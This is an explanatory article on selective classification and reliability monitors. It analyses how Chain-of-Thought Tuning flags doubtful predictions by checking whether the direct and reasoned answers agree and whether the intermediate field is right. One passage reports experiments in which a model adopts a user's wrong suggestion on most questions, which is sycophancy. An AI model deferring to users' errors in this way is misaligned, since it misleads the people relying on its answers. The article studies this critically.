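# Using a language model's intermediate reasoning to flag unreliable predictions

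## Reliability monitors, intermediate steps and how a flag is scored

A reliability monitor is a rule that marks each of a model's predictions as trustworthy or doubtful without changing it. Some monitors use only the model's final label. Others also use an intermediate step, meaning anything the model predicts on the way to that label, from a single category word to a page of written reasoning.

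In *Chain-of-Thought Tuning*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to classify research abstracts in two stages, first into one of 7 broad fields and then into one of 134 topics. For an abstract about tuberculosis in China, the model gave medicine a probability of 0.52 as the field and biochemistry 0.43. From the text alone, it gave the topic polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a laboratory method for copying DNA, a probability of 0.64 and HIV/AIDS only 0.04. With medicine filled in as the field, HIV/AIDS became the leading topic, at 0.30. A reader who sees the field as well as the topic has two reasons to doubt the prediction. The top two fields were close in probability, and adding the field changed the leading topic.

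Filing abstracts is an example of classification, which means giving each input a label from a fixed list. A model's direct answer is the label it gives from the input alone. Its reasoned answer is the label it gives after producing an intermediate step, with that step in view. For the tuberculosis abstract, the direct answer is PCR and the reasoned answer is HIV/AIDS.

In larger language models, the intermediate step is usually a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes in ordinary sentences before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that a model will write such chains if its prompt includes a few solved examples with their reasoning. Because the chain comes before the answer, unlike explanations in earlier work, which typically came after, it can in principle shape the answer. Problems that need more steps also get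 more computation.

Fan and colleagues proposed the two main monitors, which check the intermediate step and flag predictions that someone should withhold or review. Direct-reasoned agreement flags a prediction when the direct answer and the reasoned answer differ. Step correctness flags a prediction when the intermediate step is wrong, regardless of the final label, and is meant for cases where somebody can supply the true step.

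### Selective classification

A classifier that may decline to answer is an old idea, with papers going back to the 1950s. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name selective classification for it and set out the definitions. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The function f is an ordinary classifier. The selection function g takes the same input and returns 1 to release the answer or 0 to withhold it, so a reliability monitor is one kind of g. Two quantities describe how the pair performs:

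coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Here X is the input, Y the true label, E an average over all cases, and ℓ the loss from an answer. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also analysed a rule based on agreement. It considers all the classifiers in a finite family that label every training example correctly, and gives an answer only when they all agree on the input's label. If the labels contain no noise and the true rule belongs to the family, these answers are never wrong, because the true rule is one of the classifiers that must agree. No other rule with that guarantee can answer more cases. Direct-reasoned agreement looks similar, but it compares only two answers, both from one model, and nothing ensures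 that either is correct, so its value has to be tested empirically. For infinite families, including linear classifiers, even the ideal rule has to withhold every answer on some data distributions.

Most monitors start from a score instead of a vote. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), the system gives each prediction a confidence score and withholds every prediction below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is good, also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every coverage. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better, but the area doesn't show the risk at the particular coverage a user wants. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific reasoning, therefore reports the error at 80% and 90% coverage as well as the area.

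Geifman and El-Yaniv got their best results from the score that took the least computation, the highest probability in the model's own output. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their network mislabelled about 6.5% of images. When the network answered only if that probability passed a threshold, the error fell to 0.92%, and it still answered 78.6% of cases. On the larger ImageNet collection, the same score left an error of 10% when the network answered 60% of cases. At the same coverage, a method that takes more computation, running the network many times with parts of it randomly switched off, left an error of more than 20%. These results are for image classifiers, but a language model's own probability also takes no extra computation and can be hard to beat.

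### Precision and recall of a flag

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and 20 of them are wrong. A monitor flags 25, of which 15 are wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Coverage is 75%. Of the 75 released answers, 5 are wrong, so selective risk is 5/75, or 6.7%, compared with 20% without a monitor. The precision of the flag is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, which is 15/25, or 60%. Its recall is the share of wrong predictions that the monitor flags, which is 15/20, or 75%. The other 10 flagged answers are correct, but a reviewer still has to read them.

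Precision and selective risk are tied together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, derived an identity which, for a monitor that leaves the answers unchanged, comes down to

selective risk = r₀/c − ((1 − c)/c) × precision

where r₀ is the error rate before any flagging and c is coverage. The example gives 0.20/0.75 − (1/3) × 0.60 = 0.267 − 0.200 = 0.067, as before. Once the model and the coverage are fixed, precision alone determines selective risk. Setting precision equal to r₀ makes the right-hand side equal r₀ as well, so a flag helps only if flagged predictions are wrong more often than predictions in general. A precision of 60% may sound poor, with two flags in five wasted. The bar it has to clear is 20%.

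### When withholding costs less than answering

Whether catching 15 errors justifies 10 needless reviews depends on how harmful an error is compared with the burden of a review. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimum rule for rejecting cases. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states the rule compactly. A case is rejected whenever the probability of its most likely label is below a threshold t, which depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection.

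The derivation is short. Let a wrong answer cost Cₑ, a withheld case Cᵣ, and a right answer nothing. If the likeliest label has probability p, answering costs (1 − p) × Cₑ on average and withholding costs Cᵣ. Withholding is cheaper when

p < 1 − Cᵣ/Cₑ

If an error is ten times as bad as a review, the threshold is 0.90. If an error is only twice as bad, the threshold is 0.50, and a two-class system should never withhold a prediction because the more likely label always has a probability of at least 0.50.

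The same arithmetic works for a yes-or-no flag, with the error rate of each group in place of the individual probability. If releasing an error is as bad as doing ten reviews, releasing all 100 predictions in the earlier example gives a loss of 200 reviews. Using the monitor gives a loss of 75: 25 for the reviews and 50 for the five errors it misses. If an error is as bad as twenty reviews, the monitor's loss rises to 125, while reviewing all 100 cases gives a loss of only 100, so even a quite accurate monitor may not be worth using. The break-even error rate has dropped to 5%, and the unflagged group, at 6.7%, is now too risky to release.

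Chow's rule assumes that p is the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The rule also requires someone to specify the costs, and the simple form above gives every error the same cost, which is seldom realistic in medicine or law. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to say how bad an unnecessary handover is relative to a missed one. The usual alternative, covered in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), is to set a ceiling on selective risk and answer as many cases as the ceiling allows.

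### Calibration and ranking

A confidence threshold of 0.90 works as intended only if predictions with a stated confidence of 0.90 are correct nine times in ten. Calibration is this match between stated confidence and how often predictions are correct. Miscalibration is commonly measured by expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight.

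A well-calibrated model does not necessarily give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. If a model assigned a confidence of 0.80 to each of the 100 predictions, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 80 are right, but a monitor could not use those scores to tell which answers were wrong. Conversely, a model that assigned 0.52 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one would be badly calibrated, yet a threshold between the two values would catch every error.

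Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that any recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order accepts the same cases at a given coverage, so it cannot change selective risk. They ran tests on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. Temperature scaling, the most widely used recalibration method, divides the model's raw scores by a constant. It can reorder some cases, but in these tests it reduced calibration error and left selective performance largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder predictions, gave the largest improvement.

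An intermediate step helps a monitor choose better cases to flag only if using it ranks the predictions in a different order from the model's own probability. Some predictions that the probability ranks as safe have to become more doubtful, or some that it ranks as doubtful have to become safer. If the direct and reasoned answers disagree only where the model's probability was already lowest, checking for disagreement doesn't improve the monitor's choice.

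### Comparing monitors at equal coverage

The first comparison for the invented monitor is with random flagging. Flagging 25 of the 100 predictions at random would catch 5 of the 20 errors on average, leaving 15 errors among the other 75 answers. The error rate would still be 20%, but a report that counted released errors per 100 questions would show an improvement from 20 to 15. Zhang and colleagues made this objection to several commonly used measures, some of which reward a system just for answering less.

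A perfect monitor ranks every wrong prediction below every right one. By Rabanser and Papernot's formula, a model with accuracy a can then reach zero error at any coverage up to a, and its best possible accuracy at a higher coverage c is a/c. For the model in the example, perfect flagging gives no errors at 75% coverage and an error rate of 11.1% at 90%. The invented monitor's error rate of 6.7% at 75% coverage is two thirds of the way from random to perfect flagging.

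The model's own probability is a harder baseline to beat. This baseline flags the 25 predictions to which the model gave the lowest probability. If 17 of them are wrong, 3 errors remain among the other 75 answers (4%), and the monitor has done worse than probabilities the model had already produced. If only 11 are wrong, 9 errors remain (12%), and the monitor has done well enough to justify its extra computation.

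Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, ran this kind of comparison on five small open models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and then judged whether its own answer was true or false; the probability of "true" served as the confidence score. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult reasoning questions, the self-check raised this figure for Qwen-7B to 0.886, from 0.555 with the length-adjusted answer probability. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, the same model gained much less, from 0.593 to 0.667, and TinyLlama-1.1B fell from 0.562 to 0.363, worse than guessing. The plain answer probability, with no adjustment for length, often did better than the self-check on TruthfulQA. Whether the self-check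 improved on the answer probability thus depended on the task, the model and whether the probability was adjusted for length.

Such comparisons all have to be made at equal coverage. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so the first model's higher accuracy may not mean it is more careful. A yes-or-no check such as direct-reasoned agreement gives a single point of accuracy and coverage, while a probability gives a whole curve, so the fair way to compare them is to read the curve at the coverage of that point.

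Their own experiment shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, they compared TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain, with confidence thresholds on the same model before that training, keeping coverage equal. When the threshold used a basic answer probability, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 84% for TruthRL. A stronger score, based on how far repeated answers differ in meaning, reached 85%. TruthRL had seemed better at choosing which answers to withhold because the first baseline was weak, and its remaining lead came from giving better answers.

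The same confusion can arise with monitors that use intermediate steps, because the step may change the answer as well as inform the flag. Suppose the direct answers in the example were wrong 26 times in 100 and the reasoned answers 20 times. Comparing the monitor's 6.7% with 26% would credit the flag with six points of improvement that came from the reasoning, so both figures should be based on the same set of answers.

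A reliable comparison also needs enough cases. Five errors in 75 answers is an error rate of 6.7%, with a standard 95% interval of about 3% to 15%. A baseline with 8 errors at the same coverage would have an error rate of 10.7%, but 100 cases are too few to say with confidence which is better.

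## The two monitors in Chain-of-Thought Tuning

Fan and colleagues built the classifier Chain-of-Thought Tuning (CoTT) to improve accuracy, and proposed the two monitors as an extra use for it. In 2023, large language models solved many reasoning problems better when they wrote out their steps, but on ordinary classification tasks they often did worse than much smaller models trained on labelled examples. CoTT gives one of these smaller models an intermediate step, which for research abstracts is identifying the broad field.

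### How CoTT reaches a label

The model inside CoTT is BERT, a masked language model. Models of this kind learn by guessing missing words from the text on both sides of the gap, and they do not write long answers as chatbots do. CoTT turns classification into the same exercise. It puts the abstract into a template with two blanks:

(abstract), the domain is ____, the area is ____.

The domain is the field and the area is the topic. To fill the topic blank, the model computes a vector h for that position and compares it with a learned vector e(y) for each topic y:

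p(y|x) = exp(e(y) · h) / Σ exp(e(v) · h)

Here x is the abstract, and the sum runs over all topics v. The closer a topic's vector is to h, the higher its probability, and the probabilities add up to 1.

The topic blank always holds a prediction. The field blank, which Fan and colleagues call a convertible slot, can hold either a prediction or a field that has already been filled in. This lets CoTT use the same template for two steps.

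In step I both blanks are empty, and the model fills them at the same time. This gives a probability p(I|x) for every field I and p(y|x) for every topic y. The most probable field is Î. The most probable topic is the direct answer, which does not depend on Î.

In step II, CoTT writes Î into the field blank and runs the model again, which gives new topic probabilities p(y|x, Î). The most probable topic is the reasoned answer. The field shifts the probabilities but doesn't exclude any topic, so the reasoned answer can still be a topic outside Î.

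Training rewards the model for predicting the right topic in both steps and, with a tenth of the weight, the right field. A contrastive loss is also meant to make the model sensitive to whether the field fits the abstract. It compares the vector used for the direct answer with two vectors from step II, one made with the predicted field and one with a different field drawn at random. The loss falls as the direct answer's vector becomes more similar to the first than to the second.

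The contrastive loss may make monitoring less effective. It pulls the representations behind the direct and reasoned answers together whether or not the predicted field is right, so the two answers should disagree less often even when the field is wrong. Fan and colleagues did not test how the loss affects the monitors.

### Probability rectification

CoTT does not simply release the reasoned answer, because a wrong field can lead to a wrong topic. In principle, one could run step II once for every field and weight each result by the probability of that field:

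p_I(y|x) = Σ p(I|x) · p(y|x, I)

With seven fields, this takes seven runs. CoTT does only the run for Î and uses the direct probability in place of the other six:

p_I(y|x) ≈ p(Î|x) · p(y|x, Î) + (1 − p(Î|x)) · p(y|x)

Fan and colleagues call this probability rectification. The result stays close to that of step II if the predicted field has a high probability, and moves back towards the direct prediction if the probability is low. The shortcut relies on the assumption that when some other field is the relevant one, the direct probabilities are a better substitute than probabilities based on Î. This is plausible, but Fan and colleagues did not test it.

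Rectification can change the label only when the direct and reasoned answers differ. If both answers are the same topic, that topic has the highest probability in both steps, and so in any weighted average of the two steps' probabilities.

### The monitors on two abstracts

Monitor 1 flags a prediction when the direct and reasoned answers differ, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign that the model has misunderstood the field. They call this check self-consistency, a term other researchers usually use for agreement among many sampled chains of thought. Monitor 2 flags a prediction when Î is not the true field, so it applies only where someone provides the true field.

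The tuberculosis abstract from the previous section evaluates GeneXpert MTB/RIF, a PCR-based test, on 295 sputum samples. The predicted field is medicine, at 0.52.

| Topic | Direct | Reasoned | Rectified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The rectified probability of PCR is 0.52 × 0.04 + 0.48 × 0.64 = 0.02 + 0.31 = 0.33. PCR overtakes HIV/AIDS again and becomes the final label.

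Monitor 1 fires because PCR and HIV/AIDS are different topics. Fan and colleagues treat the return to PCR as a correction, which implies that PCR is the true topic. PCR belongs to biochemistry in this dataset, so the predicted field would be wrong and Monitor 2 would fire too. Both monitors would then be flagging an error that is in the reasoned answer but not in the label that CoTT releases.

The numbers in this example also conflict. If medicine has a probability of 0.52, and HIV/AIDS has a probability of 0.30 given that the field is medicine, then HIV/AIDS should have an overall probability of at least 0.52 × 0.30, or about 0.16. Step I gives it 0.04. So a disagreement between the two answers can come from inconsistency between two runs of the model as well as from real uncertainty about the field.

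The barnacle abstract compares two mitochondrial genes in 401 specimens from the west Pacific. Step I gives biochemistry a probability of 0.53 and, among the topics, gives PCR 0.25 and genetics 0.19. With biochemistry filled in, genetics rises to 0.54 and PCR falls to 0.19. The final label is genetics, with a rectified probability of 0.53 × 0.54 + 0.47 × 0.19, or about 0.375 from these rounded inputs and 0.37 in the published table.

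Monitor 1 fires again because the answer changed from PCR to genetics. Fan and colleagues' discussion of the case suggests that genetics is the true topic. If so, the field is right and Monitor 2 does not fire, but Monitor 1 has raised a false alarm, because the intermediate step corrected a wrong direct answer, as intended.

### Accuracy on Web of Science

Kowsari, Brown and colleagues (2017) collected the abstracts for *HDLTex* from the Web of Science, a large index of scientific papers. Their dataset has 46,985 abstracts, and the number of topics per field ranges from 9 in biochemistry and mechanical engineering to 53 in medicine. Fan and colleagues trained on 30,070 of the abstracts and tested on 9,397.

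Chain-of-Thought Tuning reports two scores. Micro-F1 pools all the labels, and since every abstract has one field and one topic, it amounts to the percentage of fields and topics the model gets right. Macro-F1 averages the labels' F1 scores, so a rare topic counts as much as a common one. The researchers also removed CoTT's components one at a time to see which mattered.

| Version | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
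|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no template | 85.63 | 79.07 |
| Template, no intermediate step | 86.39 | 80.43 |
| CoTT without rectification or contrastive loss | 87.17 | 82.08 |
| CoTT without contrastive loss | 87.30 | 82.28 |
| CoTT without rectification | 87.37 | 82.24 |
| Full CoTT | 87.46 | 82.49 |

The strongest earlier method in Fan and colleagues' comparison scored 87.16 and 81.93. The intermediate step accounts for 0.78 of the 1.07 points of micro-F1 that CoTT gains over the plain template. Rectification adds 0.09 points, or about 17 of the 18,794 field and topic labels in the test set. Fan and colleagues give one score per version, with no spread over repeated training runs, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

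*Chain-of-Thought Tuning* also compared its method with large language models, but that comparison is now out of date. It tested two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, on 500 abstracts after giving them four solved examples. The models reached micro-F1 scores of 40.50 and 48.50, and the paper concluded that large models still could not master some tasks of this kind. Two years later, Jiang, Sun and Goetz (2025), in *Reasoning for Hierarchical Text Classification*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to justify its choice at each level before naming the label. They developed the method on patents and reported state-of-the-art results on other widely used benchmarks. They also tested models on sorting recent European patents into several hundred subclasses. GPT-5, with no training on the task, got 56.1% right, compared with 50.7% for the best of the models trained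 on older American patents.

### How many errors the monitors catch

Fan and colleagues evaluated the monitors on the Web of Science test set and reported that both significantly improve performance. They gave the scores in a bar chart with no table of values, so readers can see that performance improved but not by exactly how much. They did not report coverage or selective risk.

Both can be calculated from a diagram in the paper's appendix, which divides the test abstracts by whether the field was right, whether the two answers agreed, and whether the final topic was right. The figures below are percentages of all test abstracts.

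| Predicted field | Direct and reasoned answers | Final topic right | Final topic wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agree | 81.5 | 8.0 | 89.5 |
| Right | Differ | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Wrong | Agree | 0.0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Wrong | Differ | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| All | | 82.8 | 17.2 | 100 |

CoTT gets the field right for 92.0% of abstracts and the topic right for 82.8%. The average of the two is 87.4, in line with the main result, a micro-F1 of 87.46. CoTT still gets the topic wrong for more than one abstract in six, which the combined score obscures.

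The same counts give each monitor's scores on the measures from the previous section. The lowest possible risk column shows the risk a perfect monitor would have at the same coverage. All figures are percentages.

| Monitor | Coverage | Selective risk | Lowest possible risk | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 17.2 | 17.2 | – | – |
| Monitor 1: answers differ | 95.6 | 14.7 | 13.4 | 70 | 18 |
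| Monitor 2: field is wrong | 92.0 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 98 | 45 |
| Either monitor | 89.5 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 53 |

Monitor 1 flags about 410 of the 9,397 abstracts, and CoTT has the topic wrong in roughly 70% of them, four times its overall error rate. The sample is large enough to put the true error rate for flagged abstracts between about 66% and 75%. Disagreement between the two answers is therefore a real warning sign, but it is rare, and more than four fifths of the errors occur where the answers agree.

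The monitor also misses most of the mistakes it was designed to detect. When the predicted field is wrong, the direct and reasoned answers still agree in 6.1 cases out of 8.0, and nearly all of those answers are wrong. The model may have misread the abstract from the start, making the wrong field and the wrong topic consistent with each other. The contrastive loss, which rewards similarity between the two steps, may add to the problem.

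Even when the field is right, disagreement between the answers helps predict errors. CoTT gets 56% of these topics wrong when the answers differ and 9% when they agree. Monitor 1 therefore catches some errors that a check of the field cannot, but it also flags nearly as many correct answers. The barnacle abstract appears to be one of these. In the tuberculosis abstract, the field was wrong and the final topic was right. This happens in only 0.2% of cases, around 20 abstracts in the whole test set, so the example overstates how often rectification produces the right topic after a wrong field.

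### The missing comparison with the model's own probability

CoTT already produces a probability for its final label. Fan and colleagues did not test whether a threshold on that probability would catch as many errors as Monitor 1, and their published counts are not enough to tell. To flag as many abstracts as Monitor 1, the threshold would select the 4.4% with the lowest rectified probability. It would beat Monitor 1 if it caught more than about 290 errors.

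A probability threshold might be about as precise as Monitor 1. If the probabilities are well calibrated, predictions whose top topic has an average probability of 0.30 are wrong 70% of the time, which equals Monitor 1's precision. The threshold would therefore at least match the monitor if the lowest 4.4% of top-topic probabilities averaged 0.30 or less, which is quite possible with 134 topics to choose from.

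The three published examples do not show that Monitor 1 is more useful than a probability threshold. In the third, about the garden dormouse, both answers are genetics and the rectified probability is 0.85. The tuberculosis and barnacle labels have rectified probabilities of 0.33 and 0.37, so any threshold between 0.37 and 0.85 would flag the same two abstracts as Monitor 1. A threshold on the probability of the field could also do this, since that probability is 0.87 for the dormouse and 0.52 and 0.53 for the other two. This second threshold would be a natural substitute for Monitor 2 when the true field is unknown, but Fan and colleagues did not test it either.

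### Flagging a wrong field or supplying the right one

Monitor 2 looks much stronger, with a selective risk almost as low as its coverage allows. Most of that follows from the structure of the labels. Each topic belongs to one field, so a model that has the field wrong will nearly always have the topic wrong as well. If a right topic always came with a right field, accuracy among the unflagged cases would simply be

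topic accuracy / field accuracy

For CoTT this ratio is 82.8/92.0, or 90.0%, and Monitor 2's actual result is 89.8%. Anyone who knew the two accuracies could have predicted that result almost exactly without running the monitor.

The same arithmetic makes weak classifiers look much better. Yoshimura and Kashima (2025), in *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models*, asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to choose a Web of Science topic directly for each abstract. With five examples in the prompt, it chose the right topic for 44.0% of abstracts and a topic in the right field for 71.3%. Among the abstracts with the right field, topic accuracy was 61.7%. Discarding the wrong fields raises accuracy by almost 18 points, although the model never produced a separate intermediate step and the check provides no information about its reasoning.

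A person who knows the true field can also give it to the model, which is more useful than withholding the answer. This cuts the 134 topics to between 9 and 53. Kowsari and colleagues' classifier allows a rough comparison because it has a separate network for each field that chooses only among that field's topics. Their best version found the right field for 90.45% of abstracts and, within the true field, the right topic for 84.66%. They multiplied the two to get an overall accuracy of 76.58%.

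| Use of the true field | Abstracts answered | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 100% | 76.58% |
| Flag wrong fields | 90.45% | 84.66% |
| Supply the right field | 100% | 84.66% |

On these figures, supplying the field gives the same accuracy as flagging and leaves no abstract unanswered. The multiplication treats abstracts with a mispredicted field as no harder than the others. They are probably harder, so the accuracy after flagging would be somewhat above 84.66%, but that gain would have to make up for leaving nearly a tenth of the abstracts unanswered.

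Fan and colleagues could have run this comparison with CoTT by writing the true field into the convertible slot, but they did not report doing so. Monitor 2 withholds 8 abstracts in 100, and CoTT would get the topic right for some of those 8 if it were given the right field. By the cost rule in the previous section, withholding them would still be worthwhile only if their error rate after the correction were higher than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If CoTT still got one in ten of them wrong, an error would have to cost more than ten times as much as a review for withholding them to be worthwhile.

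Monitor 2's coverage of 92% also leaves out the work of finding the 8 abstracts with a wrong field, which requires knowing the correct field of all 100. If a database already holds the fields, this takes no extra work, but the classifier could have used them from the start. If a person has to read each abstract to find its field, choosing the topic as well may take little extra time.

### How reliable the true field is

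Monitor 2 treats the recorded field as correct, though the dormouse abstract gives some reason for caution. The abstract reviews a rodent's shrinking range across 26 countries and never mentions genes or chemistry, yet Fan and colleagues describe biochemistry as its correct field. A careful reader could easily choose a different field, and Monitor 2 would flag a model that did so.

The origin of the labels is also unclear. Kowsari and colleagues took the fields from the Web of Science record and the topics from each paper's keywords. Du Toit, Redelinghuys and Dunaiski (2024) say in *Introducing Three New Benchmark Datasets for Hierarchical Text Classification* that this does not explain in enough detail how the dataset was created. They note that the Web of Science's own subject categories depend on the journal a paper appears in, and cite research finding that journal-based schemes misclassified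 almost half of publications in some cases. If the dataset's fields come from such categories, some of Monitor 2's flags mark a mismatch between a paper and its journal.

The grouping of topics into fields is also open to dispute. Golde, Jedema and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies*, asked language models to reorganize the whole hierarchy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved 138 of the 145 topics in their version of the dataset to a different parent category, though some of these moves may have occurred only because it added 82 intermediate categories. A small classifier trained on the new hierarchy did slightly better, with a macro-F1 of 0.802 instead of 0.785. That doesn't make the new grouping more correct, but a different grouping would change which abstracts Monitor 2 flags, even if CoTT assigned every topic as before.

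### Use in medicine and law

Fan and colleagues suggest that the monitors could be very useful in risk-sensitive fields such as medicine and law, but they didn't test them in either. The second task in their paper is relation extraction, identifying how two entities in a sentence are connected, such as an organization and its founding date. The intermediate step in this task is the type of each entity. CoTT beat the other methods on all three relation datasets, but the paper reports monitor results only for Web of Science.

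On Web of Science, Monitor 1's flags are worth reviewing if an error costs more than about 1.4 times as much as a review, since 3.1 of every 4.4 flagged answers are wrong. Once an error costs more than about 6.8 times as much as a review, reviewing every answer is cheaper than relying on Monitor 1, because 14.7% of the answers it releases are wrong. Using both monitors raises that upper limit to about 11 times. In high-stakes uses, a missed diagnosis or a wrongly decided case could easily cost more than that, which would make reviewing every answer the cheaper choice.

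## Agreement between the direct answer and the reasoned answer

CoTT's direct and reasoned answers differed for only 4.4% of abstracts, and most of its errors were on abstracts where the two agreed. How reliably agreement indicates a correct answer depends on how accurate the two answers are and how often both are wrong in the same way.

### Two labels

If the direct and reasoned answers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. With only two possible labels, two wrong answers always match, so the answers agree in 68% of cases. When they agree, they are right 0.64/0.68 ≈ 94% of the time.

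Independence is a generous assumption for two answers from one model. A simple way to weaken it is to suppose that the reasoned answer copies the direct answer in a share κ of cases and is independent in the rest. If a is the accuracy of each answer, then

coverage = κ + (1 − κ) × (a² + (1 − a)²)

accuracy when they agree = (κa + (1 − κ)a²) / coverage

| Share copied | Coverage | Accuracy when they agree | Errors flagged |
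|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 94% | 80% |
| Half | 84% | 86% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 0% |

With complete copying, the answers always agree, so the monitor flags nothing. With partial copying, the flag's recall falls but its precision stays at 50%, because when two equally accurate answers differ, each is right half the time. A monitor can therefore have respectable precision and still miss most errors, as happened with CoTT.

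Errors can also overlap without copying, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both answers are always right on half of the questions and right 60% of the time, independently, on the other half. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but they now agree in 76% of cases, and when they agree they are right 89% of the time instead of 94%. This is because all the errors are on the hard questions, where both answers are wrong in the same way fairly often.

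For two labels there is also a formula that needs no assumption about dependence. Let a_D and a_R be the accuracies of the direct and reasoned answers, and d the share of cases where they differ. Exactly one answer is right in each of those cases, so both are right in (a_D + a_R − d)/2 of all cases, and

accuracy when they agree = (a_D + a_R − d) / (2(1 − d))

Anyone who has measured the two accuracies and the rate of disagreement on a two-label task already knows how well the monitor works there.

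### Errors that fall on the same wrong label

More labels should help, because two wrong answers no longer have to match. Let s be the chance that two answers match when both are wrong. For independent answers of equal accuracy,

accuracy when they agree = a² / (a² + s(1 − a)²)

If there are ten labels and errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, s is 1/9. Two answers that are each 80% accurate would then be right 99.3% of the time when they agree. The figure would be even higher with the 134 topics in CoTT's test, but CoTT's agreeing answers were right only 85% of the time.

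Wrong answers are seldom spread evenly across the options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a legal question with four options may have only one plausible wrong answer. Setting s to 0.87 in the formula brings accuracy back down to 95%, almost the figure for two labels.

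Those were different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more when models are individually accurate or share a developer or underlying architecture. A direct and a reasoned answer share all of that and the same trained weights, so their errors may well overlap even more. However, the overlap varies widely between models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looked at graduate-level science questions that at least one of two models got wrong. Across four pairs of models, both gave the same wrong answer on 2% to 47% of these questions. The paper also cautions that a match may only mean that every model tends to choose a particular wrong option. Whatever the cause, a monitor that compares the two answers misses the error when they match.

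Two experiments show that a model can make the same error with and without reasoning. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined how four models evaluate sources. With reasoning on or off, all four responded to impossible statistics almost exactly as they did to valid ones, so comparing the direct and reasoned answers cannot reveal this error.

The other experiment, in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that the model could otherwise answer correctly both with and without reasoning. In its final stage of training, the open model Tulu followed the suggestion on 90% of arithmetic questions when it answered directly and on 1% when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, the rate fell only from 96% to 65%. Reasoning let the model recalculate a sum but gave it no similar way to check a fact. Disagreement between the direct and reasoned answers would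 therefore expose nearly all of these errors in arithmetic but only a minority on knowledge questions.

### Which answer to trust when they differ

Suppose the direct answer is right 80% of the time and the reasoned answer 90%, again with two labels and independent errors. The direct answer alone is right in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of cases, and the reasoned answer alone is right in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. So the answers differ in 26% of cases, and the reasoned answer is right in 18/26, or 69%, of them.

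Without assuming independence, the share is

reasoned answer right when they differ = 1/2 + (a_R − a_D) / (2d)

For a given gap in accuracy, the rarer the disagreements, the larger the share of them in which the more accurate answer is right. If the same two answers differed in only 14% of cases, the reasoned one would be right in 86% of those.

The flag can still be useful when the reasoned answer is preferred. In the first example, the reasoned answer is wrong in 31% of the flagged cases, compared with 10% overall. By the cost rule from the first section, withholding these answers is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a review. If the ratio is smaller, releasing the reasoned answer despite the disagreement is better.

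The reasoned answer is not always the better one. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly in 80.3% of calls without reasoning and 99.3% with it. However the direct and reasoned calls are paired, the reasoned answer is the correct one in at least 96% of the pairs with exactly one correct answer.

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) found the reverse in some models that answer questions about images. When asked which of two overlapping shapes is in front, the open model Molmo-7B-D was right 88.2% of the time when it answered directly and 13.1 points less often after a short chain of thought. These questions have two possible answers, so the direct answer must be right in at least 68% of the disagreements. Once such a model writes down a spatial relation, it answers from that sentence instead of the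 image, even when the sentence is false. On three sets of overlapping shapes, the model wrote a false relation in 57% of the cases where reasoning replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In another 24%, it wrote a true relation and then chose the wrong option. Reasoning did not lower the accuracy of six leading closed models.

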